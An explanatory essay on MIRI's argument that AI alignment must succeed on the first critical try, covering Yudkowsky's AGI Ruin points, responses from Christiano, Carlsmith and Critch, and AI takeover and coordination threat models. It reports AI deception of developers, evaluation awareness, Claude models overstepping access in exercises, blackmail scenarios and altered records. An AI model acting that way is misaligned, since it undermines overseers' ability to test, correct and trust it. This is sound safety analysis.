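# MIRI's argument that AI alignment must succeed on the first critical try

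## What does it mean that alignment must succeed on the first critical try?

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded it in 2000, and Nate Soares is its president. They wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), whose title states their forecast. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, a critique by Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), describes Yudkowsky as the central figure of an AI safety community that has no central argument. That may be true of the community, but Yudkowsky and Soares keep returning to one argument, that humanity has to get AI alignment right on the "first critical try".

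Alignment here means shaping an AI system's goals and behaviour so that it does not act against the people it affects. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work. MIRI's 2025 introduction, *The Problem*, uses "superintelligence" (ASI) for AI that substantially surpasses humans in every capacity, including science and warfare. MIRI's research leadership puts the chance of human extinction above 90% unless governments respond aggressively and soon.

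### The claim and its limits

Yudkowsky gave the argument its best-known form in June 2022, as the third of 43 points in *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*, an essay that MIRI hosts on its website. It runs roughly like this:

1. Sooner or later somebody will run an AI that is able to kill or disempower all of humanity.
2. If that AI is misaligned, it will do so.
3. Nobody will then be in a position to fix the mistake and try again.
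4. So whatever keeps such an AI from killing people has to work the first time somebody runs one.

The first premise is about what a system can do in the world. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that can design nanotechnology, get onto the internet and pay a stranger to mix the ingredients, and an AI that can build something smarter than itself on machines it has hacked. Readers who find nanotechnology far-fetched can substitute another route. As a lower bound for ASI, MIRI suggests picturing a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at ten thousand times human speed and so do about two centuries of research a week.

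The argument depends more on the second premise, which rests on what Yudkowsky calls instrumental convergence. Nearly any goal is easier to reach with more resources and more control, so a capable AI that doesn't care about people has reason to take the resources they live on and to stop them from building a rival. Someone who doubts this can accept everything else and still not be worried. But even critics tend to accept the whole argument for an AI that is powerful enough. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026*, by the pseudonymous writer lc, rejects much of the list but calls it clearly true that an arbitrarily powerful AI would kill people who had failed to align it.

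The claim that alignment must succeed on the first critical try doesn't imply any particular probability of success. Made-up numbers help show why the lack of retries matters so much. Suppose an approach to alignment has a 20% chance of working each time somebody tries it. With ten independent tries, the chance that at least one works rises to 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. Real attempts would not be independent. If all ten share a flaw, the last nine add little, but engineers who can study a failure usually do better the next time.

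Yudkowsky thinks scientists ordinarily get many tries. He imagines that people could go back four years and start again every time an AGI destroyed everything, and he expects that they would work out which bright ideas were sound within a hundred years, or about 25 attempts. If each attempt had the invented 20% chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be more than 99%.

He explicitly does not claim that alignment is impossible. He imagines a textbook from a hundred years in the future that contains the simple ideas that turned out to work. With it, he thinks, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He compares this to machine learning, where researchers spent decades using a fragile mathematical function called the sigmoid in their neural networks before they settled on max(x, 0), which is far simpler and works much better. Without the textbook,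 he expects people to make their first attempt at superintelligence with the alignment equivalent of sigmoids.

Yudkowsky sets a low bar for success. In MIRI's version of the list, anyone who builds a powerful AGI and leaves "any survivors" has solved alignment. He would accept an AGI that carries out one decisive engineering task with a less than even chance of killing more than a billion people, because he thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in reducing the chance of killing everyone below near-certainty. The objection that perfect alignment with human values is too high a standard therefore doesn't address his argument. He also treats the lack of retries and the deadline that competing developers impose as separate problems, and writes that either alone would be a terrifying challenge by historical standards.

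### Two lost space probes

Yudkowsky thought people kept misunderstanding the phrase "first critical try," so in May 2026 he tried a new word for it. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky (2026) calls a project irretrievable if a bad enough failure rules out another attempt, even though many smaller mistakes along the way may still be fixable. The founder of a shoe company can redesign the shoe many times, but the company is finished when the money runs out. Two of Yudkowsky's main examples are Mars probes.

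Viking 1 landed on Mars in July 1976. Nobody could walk over and repair it, so its engineers had built it to accept new software by radio. On 11 November 1982 controllers sent an update that was supposed to manage the ageing battery. It overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and with the antenna astray the lander could not receive the update that would have undone the damage. Engineers at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) sent commands for months, according to JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983), before they decided that they could not restore contact. (Yudkowsky has the antenna turning away from the Viking orbiter. But NASA had shut that orbiter down two years earlier, as *On this day in space! Aug. 7, 1980* recounts, so the lost link was presumably the direct one to Earth. The slip doesn't affect his point.)

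The example shows that a repair mechanism does not guarantee that a project can be recovered, because an error can disable the mechanism itself. Likewise, the ability to retrain an AI system or switch it off is useful only while it still works. Viking does not show how often such failures happen. The same lander had made the first truly successful landing on Mars and then operated there for six years, so it is also an example of people getting something very hard right early on. But Viking had no goals that could lead it to resist its engineers, as an AI might, and this difference supports Yudkowsky's argument.

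Mars Observer failed for a different kind of reason. NASA launched the $813 million mission in September 1992 and lost contact with the spacecraft eleven months later, three days before it was due to enter orbit. JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* explains that the spacecraft had switched off its transmitter to protect the transmitter tubes from shock, so there was no data from the moment of failure. Investigators considered about 60 scenarios. According to NASA's *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993), the most probable was that oxidiser had seeped past the check valves during the cruise and met fuel in the tubing when the spacecraft pressurised its tanks. The board regarded this as supported but not proven. Yudkowsky says the explosion happened when the engine restarted, but the spacecraft never reached that step.

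Managers had planned to pressurise the tanks five days after launch. According to AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994), they learned in February 1992 of trouble on other spacecraft that had pressurised early, so they postponed the step until arrival at Mars. The valves, meant to hold for five days, then had to hold for eleven months. If the board's reconstruction is right, applying a lesson from earlier missions helped cause the loss.

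That fits Yudkowsky's moral closely. NASA had flown earlier probes, had vacuum chambers to test in and knew the relevant physics exactly, but the flight conditions still differed from the test conditions in a way that mattered. The board criticised NASA for relying too much on hardware and procedures from fundamentally different missions, though it found no direct link between that weakness and the accident. The story also fits a less gloomy moral, that somebody should have retested the valves when the schedule changed. Yudkowsky chose the case because it failed, so it can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Neither probe is evidence about whether an AI's goals would turn out wrong. As he acknowledges, the losses were irretrievable only for the people whose missions depended on the probes, because humanity was still there to build the next one.

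One commenter under Yudkowsky's post asked whether "one-shot" adds anything to the observation that extinction is permanent, since extinction by asteroid would be permanent too. Another commenter gave the most useful answer, proposing that a try is critical when trying is itself likely to prevent further attempts. If a mission to deflect an asteroid fails, there may be time to send a second, but a misaligned superintelligence would be there to stop anyone from launching another.

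### When does a critical try arise?

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, analysed the phrase in 2024. He pointed out that any action that rests on an assumption is a critical try with respect to that assumption if it would be fatal for the assumption to be false. Taking a sip from a new bottle of water is a critical try with respect to whether the water is poisoned. The drinker could not learn from a mistake, but nobody minds because poison is so unlikely. Being unable to learn from failure is therefore frightening only in proportion to the chance of failure. People also sometimes get complex things right the first time, usually by practising in safer settings that resemble the real one. Carlsmith's example is the moon landing. Much of the worry about AI depends on a separate claim, that safer settings will not resemble the real one closely enough.

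He then asked when, if ever, a critical try with AI would occur. His answer relies on the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, which an AI or group of AIs has if it could take over the world by trying. Once AIs have this advantage, people are relying on what the AIs choose to do. The advantage can take four forms, some harder to avoid than others.

An AI has a *unilateral* advantage if it could take over without help from any other AI. Carlsmith counts copies of a model as one agent if they share a lineage and work towards the same outcomes in the world, so a million copies in a data centre might be a single agent. He thinks people could plausibly prevent any AI from gaining this advantage, and should try to, by spreading power widely and keeping defences strong enough that no single system could take over. That gets much harder if one system improves itself very fast or starts out far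 ahead.

A set of AIs has a *coordination* advantage if they could take over together and are able to organise the attempt. This is harder to prevent, because the natural defence against a powerful AI is to use other powerful AIs. Defending against a superintelligent hacker calls for superintelligent cybersecurity, and checking work that no human understands calls for an AI overseer that understands it. Each AI defender enlarges the group that would win if all its members turned against humans. People could rely on tools that are not agents, or deny the AIs private channels for plotting, but Carlsmith still expects that some set of AIs will eventually have this advantage if development continues unabated.

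AIs might also defeat humanity without conspiring. In a *short-term correlation* advantage, humans would lose control if enough AIs independently tried to seize power within a short period. A war, a natural disaster, or another AI's attempt could prompt many of them to try at once. Cutting off their communications would not prevent this, which is why Carlsmith thinks this form is the hardest to avoid. In a *long-term correlation* advantage, the attempts could be spread over a longer period and humans would still lose control. It would be worse for AIs to have this advantage, but it is easier to avoid. If one AI escapes in one country and another escapes elsewhere six months later, people have had six months to deal with the first.

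Developers may not notice when any of these thresholds is crossed. A takeover attempt's chance of success may rise gradually from one system to the next, and developers may not know that the critical try is under way.

### Would several superintelligences check one another?

A common hope is that if one superintelligence goes rogue, the others will stop it to protect an order they all benefit from. Yudkowsky has two replies. The simpler one is that this is a plan for surviving a critical try, and having a plan doesn't make the try less critical. If the arrangement fails, everyone is dead and nobody can design a better one. This seems right, and it is the same lesson as Viking's radio.

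His other reply is that the arrangement would fail. In the 2022 list he predicts that twenty superintelligences with different goals would cooperate and leave humanity out. Their bargains would depend on each party reasoning about the others' code, which humans cannot do reliably. He imagines an AI with the secret goal of making paperclips checking nanotechnology designs from an AI with the secret goal of making staples. The designer commits to sharing half the universe with any checker that lets its designs through. If the checker can verify the commitment, both do better if it approves a design that kills everyone. In 2026 Yudkowsky argued from bargaining theory that very capable negotiators will end up close to a Pareto-optimal deal, one that cannot be improved for any party without making another worse off. Sparing the Earth and its sunlight would leave them with less and give them nothing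 in return, so the deal would not include it.

This second reply assumes that none of the superintelligences cares about people, which Yudkowsky states as a condition. If even one did, and had bargaining power, an efficient deal should include something for humans. The reply also assumes that the AIs can communicate and verify one another's promises. Carlsmith's proposals for blocking coordination are aimed at AIs only somewhat smarter than people, which may or may not have that ability. He too thinks blocking coordination would be difficult with AIs far beyond that level. He and Yudkowsky may disagree less about superintelligence than about how much people can do before it arrives.

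### More than one critical try

Succeeding on the first critical try may not be enough. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in a comment on Yudkowsky's post that there will probably be several critical tries in a row. He expects each generation of AI to build the next, and an aligned generation may still produce a misaligned successor. If two independent tries each carry a one-in-three risk of failure, the chance that at least one fails is 5/9, or about 56%. Kokotajlo expects the series to end, because sufficiently capable AIs should eventually find an alignment method that works for all their successors. The alignment researcher Sam Marks, who is more hopeful, also expects a finite number of rounds, but he thinks preparation with weaker AIs can substantially lower the overall risk.

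Kokotajlo sees two ways to make a critical try less dangerous in advance. Developers can run large tests in conditions very similar to the real ones, so that the try is no longer really the first of its kind. Or they can surround the AI with monitoring and redundant safeguards, and perhaps pay it for good conduct, so that a failure would be survivable.

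## Why might experience with weaker AI systems not be enough?

Tests on weaker AIs make the critical try less dangerous only if they resemble it. Yudkowsky expects that they won't resemble it nearly enough, and he gives his reasons in points 10 to 14 of his 2022 list. These reasons all depend on distribution shift, a difference between the conditions in which developers train or test a system and those in which people use it.

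### From safe training to dangerous use

Developers train current models partly by scoring their outputs and adjusting the models to make high-scoring outputs more likely. They can't do this with a misaligned AI that is able to kill everyone, because nobody would survive to score the output and adjust the model. So, according to point 10 of Yudkowsky's list, the training must take place on AIs that are passively safe, meaning too weak to do serious harm even if misaligned. The good behaviour it produces must then carry over to AIs that are strong enough to do such harm. Yudkowsky sets a low threshold for danger, and in MIRI's version of the list, an AI much smarter than people could probably do harm merely by producing text for them to read.

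Point 11 gives cost as another reason for the gap between training and use. A developer can let a program play a game millions of times, but a million failed attempts at building nanotechnology would be too expensive. Some tasks don't allow even a thousand attempts, because other people would notice the early ones. An AI that can do such a task must have learned the skill on tasks that are cheaper to repeat, and its alignment has to carry over to the new task along with the skill.

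Greater ability also changes the situation by itself (point 12). A more intelligent AI has options in the world that a weaker one lacks, and probably new ways of thinking. For example, a model that can't find flaws in software never has to choose whether to exploit one. Such problems may not appear in weak systems, or they may return later after developers suppress them there.

Yudkowsky's main example of a late problem, in point 13, is an AI that deliberately behaves better than it otherwise would in order to mislead its developers. He argues that if we know nothing else and guess that deception comes midway through the sequence of alignment problems, about half of the problems will first appear after AIs have started to deceive, when test results are hardest to trust. This rough estimate rests on a guess made in ignorance, as he acknowledges, so it shouldn't carry much weight, but his argument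 only requires that some of the lethal problems appear late.

Researchers could try to produce the problems expected in stronger AI systems early, in a laboratory. Yudkowsky agrees that this would help if they could foresee all the dangerous problems, cause them in a weak system, and find solutions that still work in a strong one, but he thinks meeting all these conditions sounds hard. It looks especially hard in the case described in point 14, where an AI sees that it could successfully kill and replace its programmers. Researchers can give a weak model a fictional scenario in which it seems to have that option, but the model doesn't really have it and may have good reason to doubt the scenario.

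In 2026 Yudkowsky compared the problem to deciding whether to trust someone with a billion dollars. Watching what the person does with ten dollars doesn't answer the question. Even if the person's character and intelligence stay the same, a thief can work out which sum is worth stealing. People do end up managing billions, partly because they have a good record with smaller sums. But their employers also rely on auditors and courts, which still exist after an employer has trusted the wrong person.

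### The sharp left turn

Yudkowsky's points explain why alignment might fail to carry over. In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares argues that ability will carry over anyway. He expects some team's AI to eventually perform well far outside its training, well enough to master physics, bioengineering and psychology. He calls this the "sharp left turn" and predicts that the AI will not stay aligned when it happens.

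His analogy is human evolution. Natural selection favoured apes that left more descendants. It gave them hunger and sexual desire, which served that end in their environment, but not the goal of leaving descendants. When humans became clever enough to understand reproduction, they didn't adopt it as their purpose, and they invented condoms. Human abilities generalised far enough to land people on the moon, but the match between human desires and reproductive success did not generalise.

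Soares also argues that training pushes an AI towards general abilities more strongly than towards any particular goal. Very different tasks all reward accurate beliefs and good planning, so training on almost anything develops these same abilities. No particular goal gets comparable reinforcement, because good planning is useful for any goal. And an AI with its own goals has a reason to get rid of trained habits that interfere with those goals, such as letting people switch it off.

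Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its AIs in games and simulations to follow instructions, accept being shut down and answer moral questions well. Everything works, the staff conclude that alignment was easy, and then the turn comes. Good results from current models would therefore not reassure him much. He admits that this makes his view look unfalsifiable, and that people who are sceptical now are likely to remain so until it is too late. He says that a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could AIs that pass certain thresholds of ability without the turn, but he can't specify the thresholds in advance. Well-behaved models therefore fit his prediction about as well as they fit the opposite one.

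The analogy is weakest where it treats developers like natural selection, which had no foresight and could not respond to the invention of condoms. Soares accepts that people who can foresee a problem and adjust the training have a better chance. A later review of the debate, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, also presents the opposite case, that alignment generalises further than capabilities. It attributes the disagreement partly to different assumptions about how autonomous the AIs are and how closely people supervise them, and reaches a mostly pessimistic conclusion. If supervision keeps up with ability, developers can correct an AI's goals as it changes. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, thinks there is a good chance of something like this.

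### Learning something and learning enough

Christiano answered Yudkowsky's list in June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*. He agreed that alignment has to succeed on the first critical try, but accused Yudkowsky of conflating this with the claim that nobody can learn anything about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. Christiano expects researchers to learn a great deal from trial and error, as they do in ordinary research and development.

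Yudkowsky replied in 2026 that the question is whether people will learn enough. NASA learned a lot from its earlier probes and still lost Mars Observer. In the 2022 list, Yudkowsky did grant that people can gather "all sorts of information" from weaker systems, so Christiano's paraphrase was an exaggeration, though an understandable one given how little use Yudkowsky expected that information to be.

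Christiano also denied that there has to be a drastic shift. Developers can keep training an AI as its abilities grow, so that each step takes it only a little beyond what they have already checked. Yudkowsky answers that however small the steps are, the evidence still comes only from experiments that people survived. A commenter under his 2026 post compared this to testing nuclear bombs when one of a certain size might ignite the atmosphere. Tests at a tenth and then two tenths of that size don't help if nothing happens until the full size. The comparison is fair if the danger gives no early signs, but Christiano expects some.

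Deception is the main reason experience with weaker AI systems might not be enough. AIs will probably try to deceive people before they are good at it, so researchers can catch clumsy attempts and study them, as Sam Marks argued in 2022. Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" already replies to this in points 12 and 13. A remedy that works on clumsy deceivers may not work on skilled ones, and developers may not be able to tell when it has stopped working.

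Christiano's other hope is that AIs will speed up alignment research before they become catastrophically dangerous. Yudkowsky's 2026 post answers this with little more than a joke, in which French generals plan to kidnap a German infant and ask him how to beat Germany when he is old enough to know but too young to lie. Jackson Wagner, a former aerospace engineer who was otherwise sympathetic, complained in the comments that he couldn't find a proper MIRI reply to what may be the leading hope for AI going well.

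Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, 2025) thinks that handing much of alignment research to AIs is a very good plan. But developers would have to align the AI researcher first, which might require solving some of the hard problems, and its work might take too long if companies are racing each other. People who had not worked on those problems themselves would also struggle to judge its progress.

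### Does the argument need a fast takeoff?

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, says the weakest part of their case is the idea that a laboratory might stumble into superintelligence overnight. In 2026 Yudkowsky denied that a single critical try implies such a sudden takeoff, and used the fall of France to explain why.

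France began building the Maginot Line, a chain of forts along its borders, in 1929. It left the forested Ardennes lightly defended because its planners thought a German army would need at least three days to get through, and more probably a week, which would give France time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans organised the crossing carefully, protected it from the air, and came through too fast. Their battalions crossed the border one after another rather than all at once, but seeing the first come out of the forest did not give France time to build new defences before the next arrived.

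A commenter objected that this misreads the Maginot Line. Citing the historian Bret Devereaux, the commenter argued that France built the forts to push a German attack into the Low Countries, where its field army could meet it, and that the forts did this. Yudkowsky answered that the French high command had ignored war games that exposed the danger in the Ardennes. The example is still useful, but its lesson changes. If the war games had already revealed the weakness, France failed more because its generals ignored the tests than because the tests were unlike the real war. Another commenter pointed out that having only one try doesn't guarantee failure, since Germany also had only one and won.

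The argument depends on things going wrong faster than people can notice and correct them, which can happen even during a takeoff that lasts for years. As a hypothetical example, if a new generation of AI arrived every six months and developers needed a year to find and fix a subtle flaw, they would fall further behind with every generation.

The speed of takeoff still affects how likely failure is. A slower takeoff gives researchers more intermediate systems to study, smaller gaps between them and more time to act on what they find. Soares's version of the argument depends more on suddenness, because he expects abilities to jump and alignment to fail at the same time. The jump he has in mind doesn't require the AI to rewrite itself, since humans outstripped other animals without being able to redesign their own brains. The reviewer in The Argument thinks that early cases of deceptive AI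 have already taught researchers a lot, and is less convinced than Yudkowsky and Soares that waiting for more is too dangerous. How dangerous it is to wait depends heavily on the speed of takeoff.

### How much carries over?

In a comment on the 2026 post, Marks wrote that the value of preparing with weaker AIs depends on how long developers have them, how well developers use the time, and how similar the weaker AIs are to the later ones. He complained that Yudkowsky often lists ways this preparation could fail but seldom engages with the best reasons to expect it to succeed. Marks and another commenter concluded that the real dispute is over how much transfers from weak systems to strong ones, a question Yudkowsky's analogies can't settle.

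Yudkowsky argues, in effect, that the step from weaker AI systems to superintelligence must be far bigger than the step from testing equipment in a vacuum chamber to using it in space, and that denying this would be absurd. But a big difference doesn't always make earlier experience unreliable. A calculator adds numbers far larger than any its makers checked, and they can rely on it because they know why it works. Yudkowsky's stronger point is that nobody understands the inside of an AI nearly that well.

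Daniel Kokotajlo added that an AI might be able to tell when it is being tested and behave accordingly. A space capsule can't do this, so engineers can test it with a dummy of the right weight in place of an astronaut. Kokotajlo also thinks that even an AI that isn't trying to fool anyone could change its mind later, when it is working among a huge number of copies of itself and encountering ideas that weren't in any test.

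People who disagree modestly about how likely each safeguard is to carry over from weak AIs to dangerous ones can disagree greatly about the chance of survival. Suppose, for illustration, that a project relies on ten safeguards that have all worked on weak AIs, and that it succeeds only if all ten also work on a dangerous one. If each has an independent 90% chance of working, the project's chance of success is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each has a 99% chance, the project's chance is about 90%.

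Both assumptions are doubtful, and the result depends on them. If ten safeguards that are each 90% reliable always hold or fail together, the chance that all of them hold is 90%, not 35%. If one working safeguard is enough and the ten fail independently, all of them would fail only once in ten billion cases. In this second case, however, a shared weakness raises the risk, because an AI that can defeat one safeguard may be able to defeat the rest. In the extreme case, where they all fail together, the project's chance of success is back at 90%. Developers can reduce this risk by making safeguards that back each other up and fail for different reasons. But they would still have to estimate each safeguard's reliability, and their measurements come from weak systems.

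### What current models show

Developers can now measure how often models notice tests. In one set of simulated audits, Anthropic used tools that read a model's internal activity, and a judge scored each transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant the readings linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice by the model. The pseudonymous writer cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that 43% of transcripts from Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score, compared with 32% to 36% for three other recent Claude models. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse.

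A test can become useless if the AI system recognises it as a test. Anthropic withheld the full results of one set of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5 because the model had often recognised the scenarios as tests, according to a company explanation that the software developer Simon Willison quoted in October 2025. The company did not trust the results to show how the model would behave in a real emergency.

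Models don't always behave better in tests, however. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared six models on long tasks in which the models ran into warnings, restrictions or obstacles. All six behaved worse in the tests than in comparable real use. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for made a large one, and the direction of the effect depended on whether the explanation was correct. This is evidence against the simplest fear, that current models behave well only when they think someone is checking. But it is also a reason to be cautious about relying on tests, because the results depended on what the models thought the tests were for.

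The most serious recent failures came from mistaking real systems for simulated ones. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left the models connected. One model, Claude Mythos 5, kept asserting that it was in a simulation despite plenty of evidence that the systems were real. Anthropic had not found signs of misalignment this severe in its audits before release, and it had never tested an exercise with such conflicting evidence about what was real.

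When Anthropic later recreated the situation, Claude Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and two newer models in about 30%. This looks like the learning Christiano expects, in which developers find a failure, study it and see less of it in the next models. But the newer models took harmful actions only after stating that they were in a simulation, which was true this time, so Anthropic is cautious about applying the lower figure to the real world. The incidents also do not test the central fear, because Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no coordination between AIs, and none of the models was in a position to take over anything.

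Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published that October, describes four kinds of less severe behaviour, with minimal effects in the world. In some cases, Claude worked around a restriction instead of stopping. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that in another case, Claude Haiku 4.5 told a local police department that it might have information about a homicide. Anthropic found these cases rather than producing them in a controlled experiment, so they are weak evidence of how common such behaviour is. Southern's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access in its internal evaluations. That was sensible, but it made the tests less like real use, which is the trade-off in point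 10.

Fixing one failure doesn't prevent others. In 2025 Anthropic found that models from several developers would resort to blackmail in invented scenarios. In the summer of 2026 it noted substantial progress against that behaviour and described four other kinds of failure in AI agents, including altering records and mislabelling a transcript. Christiano could point to the progress and Yudkowsky to the new failures, but neither piece of evidence shows whether a problem that developers have suppressed in weak systems will come back in much stronger ones.

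In November 2025, Hubinger assessed which of the expected alignment problems had actually arrived. He considered current models pretty well aligned but remained very worried. He thought developers had not yet really faced the classic problem of supervising an AI smarter than its supervisors, because people could still read what a model had done and judge it. They had faced only an easy form of another problem, which is making sure that a model behaves well for the right reasons, so that it will also behave well where nobody can check. The misaligned models they caught tended to write out their bad reasoning openly, and invented scenarios were enough to expose them.

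At the start of 2024, he had estimated the probability of catastrophe by three routes. He gave 5–10% to misalignment that arises when a model learns to predict text, and by late 2025 he had lowered this to 1–5%. He gave 10–15% to reward-based training that brings out a misaligned character in the model, a category that includes most of the failures so far. His highest estimate, 20–25%, was for training AIs to pursue goals in the world over long periods, as a company's chief executive does, because such work rewards gaining resources and influence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* he wrote that developers had not meaningfully encountered this third problem yet, since they had done little training of that kind.

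The incidents of 2026 make one part of this look less secure. In July, Anthropic's staff concluded from the transcripts of the cybersecurity exercises that the cases were closer to operational failures than to misalignment. By September they had decided that the models' reasoning was biased and that they themselves had trusted too much in what Claude said it believed. People could still work out what had happened, but a first reading of the transcripts was no longer enough.

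Hubinger expects that developers will eventually need a training method they can trust without being able to check the result, which he calls "one-shotting alignment". He thinks the best evidence for such a method will come from careful trials on "model organisms", models that researchers have deliberately made misaligned in a known way. This is close to what Yudkowsky described in point 13 and faces the same difficulty, which is that a method that works on the artificial flaw also has to work on the natural one, in an AI that may be much better at hiding it.

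## Why not build only safe, weak systems, and what would a careful project need?

Yudkowsky thinks that a developer who avoided the critical try by building only passively safe AI would protect nobody, because other developers would still build AI that is not passively safe.

### The time limit

Graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips on which developers train most AI, are all over the world, and researchers keep publishing better algorithms, so weaker and weaker actors become able to build a dangerous AI. In point 4 of the 2022 list, Yudkowsky guesses that two years after the leading actor becomes able to destroy the world, five other actors will be able to as well. He doesn't derive these numbers, but his argument would still hold if it took four years. He thinks an agreement among the most powerful actors to hold back would only postpone the deadline, unless progress in both chips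 and software stopped everywhere.

A developer that stops at a weak system doesn't prevent others from building a dangerous one (point 5). In the version on MIRI's website, Yudkowsky writes that a sponge is passively safe too, but building one doesn't keep Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. The spread of the technology is a problem even if everybody is fairly careful. Suppose each of six actors has an independent 90% chance of handling a dangerous AI safely. The chance that all six do is 0.9⁶, or about 53%, and with twenty actors it is about 12%.

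### The pivotal act

Yudkowsky concludes that somebody has to use an aligned AI to stop the others while few projects have one. He calls this a pivotal act, a single large action that prevents anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. (MIRI's edited version of the list mostly says "pivotal use".)

Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is "burn all GPUs", in which an AI designs tiny machines that find and destroy the world's AI chips. He says he doesn't advocate this, because the machines would have to work in a very complicated open environment, which would make the AI needlessly hard to align. But every pivotal act he knows of is outside what people consider acceptable to propose, so he picked one that he could disown and that still indicates how much power is needed. He calls it a mild overestimate of the power needed. If it weren't, he admits, burning all GPUs would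 be the smallest sufficient act and therefore the right one, and he couldn't disown it.

He uses the example to test alignment proposals by asking how each method would align an AI that could shut down every GPU in the world. Many proposals turn out to be about an AI too weak to do that, or to give no reason to think the method would work on one strong enough.

In point 7, Yudkowsky argues that no pivotal act is weak enough for a passively safe AI to carry out. If people could carry out such an act without AI, they could do it now. If they can't, because rivals of about equal strength would resist, they need an AI that can do what they couldn't have worked out themselves, and he thinks such an AI would no longer be weak enough to be safe. He mentions the idea of having GPT-4 argue scientifically about everything on Twitter, which might improve public debate but wouldn't stop a rival laboratory.

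This reasoning overlooks that an AI can be useful because it is fast and cheap, without being cleverer than its users. A million copies of a modest model might do something that no organisation could afford to pay people to do. Yudkowsky answers that people have looked for a weak pivotal act without finding one. That is decent evidence about single acts that would stop a determined rival, but much weaker evidence about what many smaller measures could do together.

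He also does not think a developer could make an AI that is strong only at the one permitted task. For example, whatever an AI learns in order to drive red cars also lets it drive blue ones. An AI performing a pivotal act is therefore like a nuclear reactor core, which is safe only as long as its design actively keeps it from melting down (point 9).

A careful developer would want to make the first critical try with the weakest AI possible, but that AI has to be strong enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. If stopping them took less power, for example because governments were already restricting chips, a weaker AI would be enough and the try would be less dangerous.

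### Does one actor have to do it all?

In his reply to the list, Christiano called the idea of a pivotal act misguided. He argued that aligned AIs could lower the risk by helping with alignment research, by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous unaligned AI is, and by taking up the opportunities that a hostile AI would need to grow quickly. None of these contributions has to be decisive on its own. He also thinks looking for one decisive act gives people an unrealistic picture of what AI companies should do.

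Christiano's other objection is that a laboratory strong enough to take away everyone's chips could also dictate a new world order, and states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky underestimates how forcefully governments would respond. Christiano thinks ordinary political influence is more likely to achieve the same restrictions, though it would have to be unusually successful by historical standards.

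In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions* (2022), the AI safety researcher Andrew Critch argued that the plan does harm long before anyone carries it out. A company that means to shut down its competitors by force has to hire people who can tolerate an adversarial attitude to the rest of the world. Other institutions won't want to work with it, and as it grows, its staff will start to suspect one another of disloyalty. When it finally has a powerful AI, it will feel pressure to act before anyone can stop it. Employees who leave will tell rival companies about the plan, and those companies will then fear for their own safety and race harder.

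Critch agrees that AGI could cause extinction, and that if the world lets other projects continue after the first safe AGI, one of them will probably build an unsafe AGI. But he argues that this doesn't mean the first project has to stop the others itself. A company will probably have surprising capabilities well before it has AGI, and it can show them to influential outsiders, who can then help regulate the technology. Critch wants humanity to develop ways of destroying hardware in an emergency, such as devices that emit an electromagnetic pulse, but he objects to AI companies planning to build them.

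One reader replied that believers in pivotal acts are just much more pessimistic about persuading global institutions, not making a logical mistake, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another suggested that a safe leading project could protect people through vaccines, deterrence and agreements, without shutting anyone down. But the same reader noted that safety takes time and money, so a less cautious rival might overtake the safe project, which is the same time limit Yudkowsky describes.

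Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposed that many institutions could bring about the change piece by piece. His example is an "AI immune system", in which the internet becomes far more secure and a network of pulse emitters shuts down any equipment that seems to be running a rogue AI. Several states and companies would each build and install parts of it.

Yudkowsky answered in the comments that this sounded less frightening only because it was vague. He asked who would run the emitters, how they would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use against countries that refused. He wrote that he had said "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how scary such things are. Another commenter asked what would happen if the system was in the United States and the suspected AI was in China or Russia. These are fair questions about the example,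 but they don't answer Critch's point that a plan shared among states would alarm other developers less than one company's secret plan. The disagreement is mostly about politics. Someone who thinks governments can be persuaded in time has little reason to want a pivotal act, and MIRI itself later began calling for an international halt.

### The smallest AI that would do

By 2017, MIRI had worked out how it hoped such an act might come about. In a summary that MIRI's Rob Bensinger quotes in the comments on Yudkowsky's *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects* (2022), MIRI reasons backwards from a good long-term future. It argues that humanity needs a stable period in which to decide what it wants, so humanity first has to end the period of acute danger. MIRI says that ending this period will take new technology, and that the most likely way to get it soon enough is to have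 an AGI automate a small set of science and engineering tasks.

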